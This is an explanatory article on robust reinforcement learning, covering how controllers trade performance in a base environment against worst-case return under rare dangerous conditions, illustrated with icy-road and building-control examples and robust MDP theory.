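# Trading off performance in a base environment against robustness to rare, dangerous conditions in reinforcement learning

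## The base environment, rare dangerous conditions and how a policy is scored

Reinforcement learning is a method for building controllers by trial and error. A program acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Engineers who use it usually have one main setting in mind, such as a building in ordinary weather or a car on a dry road. But the finished controller will occasionally encounter a heatwave or black ice, and behaviour that worked well in ordinary conditions can then do serious harm. Preparing the controller for these rare conditions may make it perform worse in ordinary ones, since caution tends to take more time or energy. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning study when this loss of performance is unavoidable and how a designer can choose how much of it to accept.

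Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, studied the problem in a simulated one-storey building whose ordinary weather was recorded in Arizona. Each hour the controller sets one temperature for the heating and another for the cooling. Its reward falls when it uses electricity, and also when people are in the building and a standard formula predicts that more than a fifth of them are dissatisfied with the conditions. The tests covered the Arizona weather, a hot drought, a storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and a spell of erratic weather. A controller trained only in dry air might respond to humid heat by raising the indoor temperature, which wastes energy and could threaten the occupants' health.

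### Policies, environments and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution over states, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. In the building, the state is a list of twenty numbers, including the indoor temperature, the outdoor humidity and the number of people inside.

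A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps everything observed so far to a probability for each action, though many policies use only the current state. Memory can help when the environment is uncertain, because the first few steps may reveal which environment it is.

The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Theorists often discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so what matters is the expected return:

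J(π, φ) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The environment parameters φ are the numbers that determine how the environment behaves, such as friction. Jang and colleagues use five, which shift the average outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunlight. Each value of φ yields its own transition probabilities and therefore its own Markov decision process. The base environment φ₀, which many papers call the nominal environment, is the one in which the policy's performance has priority. For Jang and colleagues, it is the recorded Arizona weather. A rare dangerous condition is a value of φ that seldom occurs and under which a policy tuned to φ₀ can fail badly.

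Someone also has to choose the uncertainty set, Φ, which is the collection of environments to guard against. It can be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes another option, a set containing all transition probabilities within a chosen distance σ of the nominal ones. Grand-Clément suggests that if the probabilities are estimated from data, the distance can be based on their confidence intervals, which are wider where there are fewer observations.

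These choices determine what "the worst case" means. Jang and colleagues limited outdoor temperature to between −31.05 °C and 60.7 °C, and the upper limit is about four degrees above the highest air temperature ever recorded on Earth. A designer who guarded against everything within those limits would give up some performance in the base environment to prepare for heat that has never been recorded.

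### Three scores and a cost

The base return of a policy is J(π, φ₀), its expected return in the base environment. The average return counts every environment in proportion to its probability p(φ):

average return = sum over φ of p(φ) × J(π, φ)

The worst-case return drops the probabilities and keeps only the lowest value in the uncertainty set:

worst-case return = minimum over φ in Φ of J(π, φ)

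The cost of robustness is the base return that a policy gives up compared with the best policy for the base environment alone:

cost of robustness = (maximum over all policies π′ of J(π′, φ₀)) − J(π, φ₀)

The performance a robust policy gives up in the base environment is measured in the same units as the return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), a study of rules for adjusting a patient's treatment over time, scores policies in months. A policy trained on the nominal patient model alone reached 50.35 months in that model. Policies trained for robustness reached 48.13 to 48.77 months, a loss of 1.58 to 2.22. When the patients' parameters varied, even with no adversary choosing them, the nominal policy fell to 45.74 months, while the robust policies rose to between 53.07 and 53.45.

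A policy can sometimes be made robust with almost no loss of performance in the base environment. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems with noisy measurements, where an adversary picks the distribution of the noise. The robust policy cut worst-case costs significantly and lost almost no performance when the noise followed the nominal distribution.

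*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "statistical price of robustness", in a different sense, to discuss how many samples a learner needs to find a good robust policy. For one common measure of distance between transition probabilities, Chi and colleagues report that learning a robust policy takes no more data than learning an ordinary one, and less when the uncertainty set is large. The robust policy may still earn less reward in the base environment.

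### Fast or slow on a road that may be icy

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to spot in advance. In a version of this example with invented rewards, driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −90 on ice, while driving slowly earns 6 on a dry road and 4 on ice. The dry road is the base environment. Ice is present with probability 1 percent, and the car must commit to a speed before it can tell whether the road is icy.

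| Policy | Base return (dry) | Return on ice | Average return | Worst-case return | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −90 | 9.0 | −90 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 4 | 5.98 | 4 | 4 |

The averages are 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9.0 for the fast policy and 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 4 = 5.98 for the slow one. The fast policy scores 4 points higher on base return and about 3 points higher on the average, but the slow policy scores 94 points higher on worst-case return.

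In this example, driving fast has both the higher average and the higher base return, but the two scores can rank policies differently. If the probability of ice were above about 4.1 percent (4/98, where the two policies' averages are equal), driving slowly would have the higher average. Driving fast would still have the higher base return, which doesn't depend on how likely ice is. Other scores lie between the average and the worst case. Conditional value at risk, for instance, averages over only a chosen worst share of outcomes.

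The right way to score a policy depends on what the points represent. A −90 once in a hundred trips might be tolerable if it represents a dented wing, but is plainly intolerable if it represents a death. Averaging can still work if a death carries a far larger penalty, but people must then agree on that penalty and know the probability of ice. For rare events, they often can do neither. For tasks with safety constraints, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for comparing robust methods, counts harm as a cost separate from the reward and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget.

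The gap between 10 and −90 comes from invented numbers, but it can be just as wide in theory. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the optimal policy for the nominal model can do about as badly in the worst case as an arbitrary policy. A high base return alone is therefore no evidence of safety under other conditions. The nominal policy's worst-case shortfall against the best robust policy can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is as fast as any difference in discounted return can grow when rewards are bounded.

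### The robust objective

A robust Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and rewards of the ordinary model and replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. The standard goal is the policy with the highest worst-case return:

maximise over π the minimum over φ in Φ of J(π, φ)

Researchers often treat this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and then an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the environment where that policy scores lowest. In Grand-Clément's basic version, Nature picks once, before the episode starts, and cannot change the environment during it. In the icy road example, the minimum score is −90 for the fast policy and 4 for the slow one, so the robust choice is to drive slowly.

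Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, describe such a decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The objective averages over chance events within an environment but assumes the worst about which environment it is. A policy's score can therefore depend on whether a danger is modeled as a separate environment or as a chance event within one. The fast policy scores −90 when ice is one of two possible environments. If ice is instead a 1 percent chance event inside a single environment, the same policy on the same road has a worst-case return of 9.0, because the uncertainty set now has only one member.

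The nominal parameter φ₀ does not appear in the formula. *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, by Xu and Mannor, describes the nominal parameters in worst-case analysis as "just an element of the set of feasible parameters". Relabeling ice as the base environment would not change the robust answer, and neither would having ice appear on only one trip in a million. Ignoring probabilities is both a strength and a weakness of the method. It rules out disastrous performance within the set without requiring an estimate of how often the disaster occurs. But Xu and Mannor object that the result may be mediocre everywhere, that it depends heavily on an uncertainty set that is often chosen ad hoc, and that it ignores the nominal parameters even when they are close to the truth.

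Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, add that the environment is seldom an opponent. Wind direction, for example, doesn't depend on what would be worst for a drone. They also show that the worst-case objective can fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. In their two-state example, only the second state gives a reward. One action reaches it with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so every policy scores zero and counts as optimal, including the one that always takes the action with half the chance of success. If ξ is 0.3 in the base environment, the actions succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6, and a designer would care a great deal which policy the algorithm returned.

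Researchers have studied robust Markov decision processes since the 1970s, and much of the difficulty is in computing the inner minimum. Ho and colleagues note that for a general uncertainty set, finding the worst case of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large problem. The common remedy is to assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary may choose the worst transition probabilities for each state independently. This makes computation manageable, but it also lets the adversary combine conditions that would not occur together. For example, it can put ice on one bend of a road and melted tarmac on the next, which no single value of φ for the day's temperature would allow.

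Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, compared robust policies on a test problem where the optimal nominal policy earns 100 in the nominal model. Robust policies computed for a rectangular set, which lets transition probabilities deviate independently in each state, lost between 0.72 and 2.19 points of base return. Robust policies for a set that ties the deviations to a few shared factors lost none, to two decimal places. So at least some of the base return lost to robustness can come from choosing a set because it is easy to compute with.

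### Safety of the finished policy and safety during learning

All of these scores apply to a policy after training has ended. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its aim as acting under perturbations at inference time. In the experiments in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), policies train only in the nominal environment and face disturbances at evaluation.

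The risks of learning a policy are separate from the risks of using it once learned. Chi and colleagues point out that collecting data can itself be high-stakes, for example in clinical trials. A learner that tried the fast policy on 1,000 real trips would meet ice on ten of them on average, scoring −90 each time. Xu and Mannor avoid this problem by computing their policy from a model, without trial and error. Jang and colleagues avoid it by training in a simulator, so no real tenants were affected. Each of their training runs lasted three million simulated hours, or about 340 years of weather.

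Safety during training does not ensure that the final policy is robust, or vice versa. A policy with a worst-case return of 4 may have wrecked thousands of simulated cars before it learned to slow down. A learner that practises only on dry roads can finish training without an accident but learn to drive fast, which is dangerous when the road is slippery.

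## Why one policy may be unable to do best in both

In the icy road example, the car that drives slowly loses 4 points on every dry trip. Such a loss can have three causes. The policy may be unable to tell which condition it faces, so one action has to serve for both. It may have met the rare condition too few times to learn what to do there. Or its network and training time may be too limited for everything it has to learn. The usual explanation is caution. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a teaching text, explains that training over a wide range of conditions can favour careful actions that work for many models but are less good for any single one. This explanation is often right, but it does not distinguish the three causes.

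The two problems also need different remedies. A car that has never practised on ice needs icy trips, and an ice sensor alone will help it little. If the car can't detect ice, more icy trips won't teach it to drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones, so it needs a sensor.

### One action for two situations

In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) describe two environments where the same action from the same state leads to a reward of 10 in one and 1 in the other. A policy whose only input is the state has to act the same way in both, so it chooses the wrong action in one of them. They call such a state a conflict state, meaning that the agent can reach it in both environments but the best action there differs. They prove that two environments either have a conflict state or share an optimal policy.

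A hidden condition doesn't always lower performance. If driving slowly earned 11 on a dry road instead of 6, it would be the better choice on both surfaces, and the car wouldn't need to know about the ice. With the original rewards, the conflict arises when the car chooses its speed, because the best speed depends on the surface.

Which speed has the higher average return depends on the probability of ice, p:

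fast: 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

slow: 6(1 − p) + 4p = 6 − 2p

The two are equal when 98p = 4, which is where the threshold of about 4.1 percent comes from.

| Share of trips with ice | Average return, fast | Average return, slow | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 5.98 | fast |
| 4.1% | 5.92 | 5.92 | equal |
| 10% | 0 | 5.8 | slow |
| 50% | −40 | 5.0 | slow |

### How often ice appears in training

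Because real ice is rare, a designer may put more of it into the simulator. If half the training trips are icy, a learner that maximises its average return will settle on driving slowly. On real roads, with ice on 1 percent of trips, it will average a return of 5.98 instead of 9.0. Jiang and colleagues worked out when changing the training mix causes this loss and when it is harmless.

Let τ be the history, meaning everything the policy has observed and done so far in the episode, and let P(φ) be the share of episodes with environment parameters φ. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each environment given the history, known as the posterior:

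P(φ | τ) = P(φ) × P(τ | φ) / (sum over φ′ of P(φ′) × P(τ | φ′))

The expected return from that point on is an average weighted by these probabilities:

V(π | τ) = sum over φ of P(φ | τ) × V(π | τ, φ)

Adjusting the training mix changes only P(φ). It does not change P(τ | φ), the chance of history τ arising in environment φ, or V(π | τ, φ), the return that policy π would go on to collect in that environment.

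If only one environment, φ*, could have produced the history, then P(τ | φ) is zero for all the others. The denominator then has only one nonzero term, and P(φ* | τ) equals 1 however common φ* was in training. For example, a car that detects ice should slow down whether ice made up 1 percent of its training or 50 percent.

A car about to leave the garage is in the opposite position, because its history is equally likely whether the road is dry or icy. The P(τ | φ) terms cancel, P(φ | τ) equals P(φ), and the training mix alone determines how likely ice appears to be. (An imperfect ice sensor puts the car somewhere in between.)

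The argument also requires training to include every environment that can occur. If φ* never appears in training, the learner gets no experience of what to do there, and recognising φ* later won't make up for that.

If training covers every situation, changing the training mix can therefore change the optimal policy only where the agent can't tell the condition from its history. The change must also be large enough. If ice rose from 1 to 3 percent of trips, driving fast would still do better on average. The agent may also remain unsure of the condition because testing for it would hurt performance too much. A car could check for ice by braking hard every few metres, but it would lose a lot of time.

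Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in a game where an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then must eat an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't see which. The apple is correct in 70 percent of games and gives a reward of 3 when it is, while the banana is correct in the other 30 percent and gives 10. The average reward is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 for choosing the banana and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for choosing the apple. The apple would be better only if it were correct in more than 10/13 of games, or about 77 percent.

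One training method favoured levels with high estimated regret, the gap between the best attainable return and the agent's own. This made the share of apple games swing, so the better fruit kept changing, and the method did worst of those tested. Sampling games at random kept the right share, but return levelled off at about 1.0 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms. When the researchers held the hidden part of the problem, the share of apple games, at its true frequency of 70 percent and let the regret method choose only the visible part, the rooms, for extra practice, the agent learned to solve more complex layouts.

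More computation does not resolve this kind of conflict. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares a planner that optimizes for a reference model with one that optimizes for the worst transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. In two of three test models, the reference planner chose the risky controller at every computing budget tried. In one of them, that controller's worst-case long-run average reward was −2, while the best possible was 0. The planner had solved its problem correctly, but that problem did not include the worst case.

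### When the policy can see the condition

If the policy instead observes φ before its first decision, it can act as the best policy for that environment would. Its return is then the highest possible in every environment, including φ₀, so its cost of robustness is zero. Its worst-case return is also the highest possible, because no other policy can earn more in any environment.

In the road example, the combined policy drives fast when the road is dry and slowly when it is icy. It earns 10 on dry roads and 4 on icy ones, for an average of 9.94, without giving up return in either condition. The trade-off curve, which shows the pairs of base and worst-case return where neither can rise without the other falling, therefore shrinks to a single point.

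Benjamins and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy optimal in every environment is guaranteed to exist only if the policy sees the environment's parameters as well as the state. Sometimes the ordinary observations already reveal the condition, so no extra sensor is needed. The policy may also not need to identify the condition exactly. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) separates the information needed to identify a hidden condition from the information needed to act almost optimally. For example, a policy that chooses between two speeds for a car needs to detect whether the road is slippery, but doesn't need the precise friction coefficient.

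The argument so far is about which policies exist, but training may not find them. Benjamins and colleagues trained a simulated walker while varying the viscosity of its surroundings from 1 to 2.5 times the default. Agents that received the viscosity as an input learned faster and reached a higher final return than agents that did not. But when they varied the length of a pendulum in a similar way, giving agents the length made no meaningful difference to mean performance.

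### Too little practice in the rare condition

Jang and colleagues' building controller receives outdoor humidity as an input, so it can detect a humid heatwave. If a controller trained only in dry air handles humid heat badly, the cause is more likely to be a lack of training in those conditions than missing information.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues report experiments that come close to isolating this cause. In one, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse sees the whole maze, including the cheese, so the same policy, going to the cheese, is best in every maze. The researchers trained with domain randomisation, which draws environments at random from a fixed distribution, and varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere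 from 0.001 to 10 percent.

In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to head for the corner unless such mazes had made up about 10 percent of its training. A game with keys and chests needed about the same share. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough.

A policy can fail on the rare mazes even when a 1 percent share amounts to a great many of them, partly because training stops short of the exact optimum. If returns lie between 0 and 1, ignoring mazes with a 1 percent share lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the share is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still come within ε of the best average return, so a learner that stops there may have learned nothing about the rare mazes.

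In the road example, a car that can see ice but drives fast anyway loses 94 points on each icy trip. If 1 percent of trips are icy, its average falls by 0.94, which a learner could well detect. If only one trip in 100,000 is icy, the average falls by less than 0.001, which is easily lost in training noise.

Running the same training for much longer made the mouse only slightly more reliable in the dish game. Raising the share of rare mazes worked much better, and according to Jiang's argument, it is safe there because the mouse can see where the cheese is. Invisible ice is harder to handle because the car gets little practice on it if it appears at its true rate, but learns to drive slowly everywhere if it appears on more than 4.1 percent of trips. Jiang and colleagues designed a method called SAMPLR for this situation.

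The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 5 × 5 grids with one goal and one cell of lava. Agents that performed perfectly on the training grids still walked into lava on new ones, and with a standard algorithm this happened even after training on 1,000 grids. In one new grid, with the whole map visible, one of nine separately trained networks would have stepped into the lava. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar grids in which 10,000 training grids were enough for perfect results, so more training grids can fix the problem, though it may take many.

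They also added a classifier that blocks moves it predicts to be dangerous. This reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent reached the goal less often than it did without the classifier, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves. If so, a more accurate classifier would reduce this apparent trade-off between safety and performance.

Scarce data and hidden conditions can be hard to tell apart. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that learning from a limited number of training conditions can make even a fully observed problem behave like a partially observed one. Several rules for acting may fit all the training environments equally well, and the learner can't tell which of them will hold in a new one. More training environments would narrow down the rules, but they wouldn't make a hidden condition such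 as ice visible.

### One network for every condition

A policy that can observe the condition and has trained extensively in it can still do worse there than a policy trained only for that condition. Training adjusts the same network weights for every condition, so an update that improves driving on ice may worsen driving on a dry road, a problem called gradient conflict.

Benjamins and colleagues compared one general agent with 64 specialists at balancing a pole on a cart. Each specialist had a different pole length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower and finished around 40 percent fewer episodes. The researchers didn't tell it how long the pole was, so some of the gap may come from this missing information and some from learning 64 versions of the task at once.

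Two teams avoided that ambiguity in 2025 by telling the policy which task it faced. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained a single policy on 10 or 50 robot-arm tasks, such as closing a door. A widened plain network matched or beat specialised designs of the same size, though the gains from widening tapered off. The extra capacity mattered most in the critic, the network that estimates future return. Shrinking the critic's layers from 1,024 units to 400 or 200 hurt performance substantially, while shrinking the network that chooses actions made little difference.

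In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that extending a standard algorithm from one task to many lowered its overall performance. They then used a much larger critic, a different training loss and a learned label for each task, and the shared agent outperformed agents trained on one task each. Gradient conflicts became less frequent as the network grew. In their humanoid tasks, however, an ordinary network got worse as they enlarged it, and only designs with built-in regularisation improved steadily. McLean's plain networks did not get worse as they grew on the robot-arm tasks, so the right way to add capacity seems to depend on the problem.

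These results show that tasks can share a network without any loss of performance. They are weaker evidence about rare conditions, because both teams trained extensively on every task. A heatwave that makes up 1 percent of a training run supplies far less data to influence how the network uses its capacity.

A network that is too small can also limit robust training. The method in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* uses an auxiliary network to calculate the worst case. Widening that network's layers from 64 to 256 units raised returns by roughly 100 to 250 percent in tests that changed the pole's length. Testing only the smaller network would have greatly understated how robust the policy could be.

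Learning can be difficult even when the best action never changes. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the training environments differed only in appearance, yet the agent learned more slowly when the range of appearances was small and performed worse when it was large. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a policy trained with domain randomisation, on randomly drawn masses and frictions, did worse than adversarially trained policies on the conditions it had practised, because it had become good only at low friction. The paper attributes this partly to optimisation difficulties. With better-chosen training ranges, domain randomisation produced the most robust policy.

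*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies capacity by penalising complex policies. Stronger penalties lowered the final return in each environment but reduced the drop in return when the environment changed. This suggests a direct trade of specialisation for robustness, though the paper acknowledges that part of the effect may arise because heavily penalised learners are still improving when the environment changes and so have less return to lose.

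### Is there always a trade-off?

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, write that there is "often" a trade-off between robustness and performance in the training environment. The trade-off is not universal. For noisy observations, they prove that some reward functions make every policy maximally robust, the simplest being a reward that stays the same whatever the agent does. For changes in the environment itself, the conflict-state result of Benjamins and colleagues shows that two environments without a conflict state share an optimal policy, so there need not be a trade-off between them.

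Some robust policies also lose almost no measured performance in the base environment, such as those Goyal and Grand-Clément computed for transition probabilities that depend on a few shared factors.

Robustness can also come partly from outside the learned policy. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) use a policy optimized for performance and a backup controller that takes over whenever a one-step prediction shows danger. When they varied the machine's mass by up to 30 percent, performance declined gradually, and the backup controller handled the situations that the policy could not.

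The width of the training range probably affects how much performance a policy loses in the base environment. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) says that domain randomisation works well in many situations but tends to produce overly cautious policies on hard problems where the dynamics or rewards vary widely. This is consistent with the robotics textbook's advice for precise work, which is to measure the important dynamics accurately and then randomise only what remains uncertain.

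In *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026), a simulated robot that handles objects while walking survives more often under its robust policy than under its general policy, but follows its targets less precisely. Switching between policies reduced the tracking error from 0.568 with the robust policy alone to 0.542, but also lowered the survival rate from 97.7 to 96.8 percent.

It is unclear which cause applies to this robot. A single network may be too small to be both precise and robust, in which case a library of policies would help. Or the robot may be unable to foresee the next push, which would make some caution unavoidable. To find out, researchers would have to test separately the effects of advance information, more practice in the difficult conditions and a larger network. None of the experiments above tests all three on a single task.

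## Weighting base return against worst-case return

When no policy is best both in the base environment and in the worst case, a designer has to decide how much of one return to give up for the other. The most direct way is to combine the two returns into one score. Xu and Mannor proposed this in 2006. The base return gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the worst-case return gets the remainder:

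maximise over π: λ × J(π, φ₀) + (1 − λ) × (minimum over φ in Φ of J(π, φ))

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary reinforcement learning in the base environment, and setting it to 0 gives the robust objective. On the icy road, the two policies score:

fast: 10λ − 90(1 − λ) = 100λ − 90

slow: 6λ + 4(1 − λ) = 2λ + 4

The two scores are equal when 98λ = 94, so driving slowly wins unless λ exceeds about 0.96. Even with 90 percent of the weight on the base return, the car would still drive slowly on every dry road. The threshold depends on the size of the returns. If driving fast on ice scored −9,000 instead of −90, the threshold would be 0.9996.

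These formulas also give the average return when ice has probability 1 − λ. Ice is the worst case for both policies, so giving the worst case a weight of 4.1 percent has the same effect as assuming ice on 4.1 percent of trips. With more environments, the two approaches may not be equivalent. One building controller may do worst in a heatwave and another in a cold snap, so the weight 1 − λ applies to a different condition for each, whereas an average over many conditions fixes all the weights in advance.

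### Tracing the curve when only the rewards are uncertain

Xu and Mannor's main results concern problems with known transition probabilities but unknown rewards. An example is a machine that wears out at a known rate but has unpredictable running costs. They call a policy Pareto efficient if no other policy with the same worst-case return has a higher base return. Every such policy maximises the weighted score for some λ, and every policy that maximises the score for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto efficient. Varying λ from 0 to 1 therefore traces the whole trade-off curve.

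To see why, let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is then a simple sum:

return = sum over s and a of x(s, a) × r(s, a)

The frequencies x depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, but not on the rewards. If two policies have different frequencies, some third policy has frequencies halfway between them. Its base return is also halfway between theirs, and its worst-case return is at least halfway, because a single set of rewards has to be bad for both original policies at once. The trade-off curve is therefore concave. Each λ corresponds to a slope, and every point on a concave curve is the best one for some slope.

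At λ = 0, the objective is pure worst-case return, so it ranks policies with the same worst case equally even if one does better elsewhere. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, two policies both have a worst-case return of 1, but one earns 1 in the second environment and the other earns 2. If the second environment is the base, any positive λ favors the policy that earns 2.

Straight stretches of the curve cause a different problem. Suppose the car drives fast on a randomly chosen share q of trips. Its base return is 6 + 4q and its worst-case return is 4 − 94q, so each extra point of base return lowers worst-case return by 23.5 points at every q. Maximizing the weighted score therefore gives q = 0 or q = 1, except at the threshold value of λ, where every q ties. A designer who wanted the car to drive fast on a tenth of trips, for returns of 6.4 and −5.4, could not get that by tuning λ. Maximizing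 base return while requiring a worst-case return of at least −5.4 would achieve it, with a Lagrange multiplier as the weight.

Random choices can also raise the worst-case return. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two actions, where one gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the policy has no information about which is which. Always taking the same action gives a return of 0 in the worst case. Tossing a coin at each step gives an average reward of 0.5 per step whichever action is rewarded, for an expected return of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy could use past rewards, it would choose the rewarded action from the second step on, and its expected return would be 9.5.

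### Finding every point in one pass

Xu and Mannor use parametric linear programming to avoid solving the problem separately for many values of λ, which would be slow and could miss parts of the curve. They assume that linear inequalities describe the possible rewards in each state, and that rewards vary independently between states. Linear programming duality, which replaces a minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, then turns the problem into one linear programme. The region of allowed solutions has flat sides and corners, and it is the same for every λ. Changing λ changes only the objective, so the best corner changes at a finite number of values of λ.

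The algorithm moves between neighbouring corners:

1. Find the best solution for λ = 0. If several tie, take the one with the highest base return.
2. Look for moves that would raise the base return. If there are none, stop.
3. Make the move that gains the most base return for each unit of worst-case return lost, record the new solution, and go back to step 2.

Each recorded solution is optimal for a range of λ, and the straight edges between these solutions complete the curve. The algorithm is based on the simplex method, and like that method, it can in theory take time exponential in the problem size, but Xu and Mannor say it works well in practice.

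### The curve for a machine that wears out

Their test problem is a machine that passes through n states of wear. At each stage, the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost, which returns it to state 1, or keeps running it, which may move it to the next state. A machine in state n must be replaced. The running cost rises with wear, and so does the uncertainty about it. In state h, the true cost may lie up to 2h/n above or below the nominal value.

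The problem is stated in costs, so lower is better. The plan for λ = 1 has a base cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. As λ falls to 0, which gives full robustness, the base cost rises 12 percent to 18.76 and the worst-case cost falls 12 percent to 25.68. On average, each extra unit of base cost reduces the worst-case cost by about 1.8 units. Because the trade-off curve is convex, the first increases in base cost above its minimum reduce the worst-case cost by at least that much per unit.

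Xu and Mannor also simulated each plan 300 times, drawing the running costs uniformly from their intervals. The plans near λ = 1 did well on mean cost but worse on measures that emphasised the most expensive runs. The nominal costs equalled the true average costs in this test, so a risk-averse operator could benefit from some robustness even with an accurate base model.

Methods that trace the trade-off curve leave the choice of a point on it to the decision maker. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, note that the literature gives little guidance on how much robustness to choose. They vary the size of the uncertainty set and compare the resulting decision rules across all possible truths, before any data arrive. In their introductory example, someone guesses the share of black balls in an urn after 50 draws and is penalised by the squared error.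 A robust rule moves the guess a tenth of the way from the observed share towards one half. This rule has a better worst case and a smaller maximum regret than guessing the observed share, but the observed share does better on average if all true shares are equally likely. The method can therefore compute a best level of robustness only after someone has picked the criterion.

### Why uncertain transitions break step-by-step planning

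Xu and Mannor show with a small counterexample that planning becomes much harder when the transition probabilities are uncertain. An episode begins with a coin toss that leads to state A or state B. From A, the policy receives a final reward of 10 in the base environment but reaches a junction in the worst case. From B, it always reaches the junction. There it chooses between a safe action that earns 5 and a risky one that earns 8 in the base environment and 4 in the worst case.

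Let λ be 0.5. If the policy reaches the junction through B, the risky action scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 and the safe action scores 5, so the policy should take the risky action. If it arrives through A, only the worst-case return affects the choice, because in the base environment the episode would have ended with a reward of 10 before the junction. The policy should then take the safe action, which returns 5 in the worst case, while the risky action returns 4.

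| Plan at the junction | Base return | Worst-case return | Weighted score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe after A, risky after B | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The best plan depends on how the policy reached the junction, even though the junction offers the same choices either way. A policy that uses only the current state can't score above 6.5, even if it randomises.

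Ordinary planning works backwards. It finds the best action and value for each late state, then uses those values to choose earlier actions. This works when a single set of probabilities governs the episode. The weighted score contains two expectations, taken under different probabilities, and a given history may be likely under one and impossible under the other. At any point, the weights that matter are in the ratio

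λ × P(τ | base environment) : (1 − λ) × P(τ | worst case)

After B, both histories have probability one half, so the weights remain equal. After A, the history that reaches the junction has probability zero in the base environment, so all the weight moves to the worst case. The weights follow Bayes' rule, with λ as the prior probability of the base environment. When only the rewards are uncertain, every history has the same probability in both environments, so the weights never change and planning backwards works.

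The history matters even under the rectangularity assumption. In the counterexample, the adversary already chooses the transitions at A and at the junction independently. That is enough to make the pure worst-case problem solvable one state at a time, but not the problem that also includes the base return.

Grand-Clément gives an example of how much memory can improve a policy's return. One action ends the episode with a return of 1 in the first environment, and another ends it with a return of 4 in the second. The wrong action gives no reward, and the episode continues from the same state with future rewards halved. Always taking the first action returns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Switching to the second action if the episode continues after one step still returns 1 in the first environment but returns 2 in the second, because the episode only continues after the first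 action in the second environment.

If policies can use memory and the number of possible models is finite, the set of achievable returns is still convex. Sweeping λ would therefore trace the curve in principle, but the computation is hard. Grand-Clément notes that even with just two transition models, maximising the equally weighted average of a policy's returns is NP-hard.

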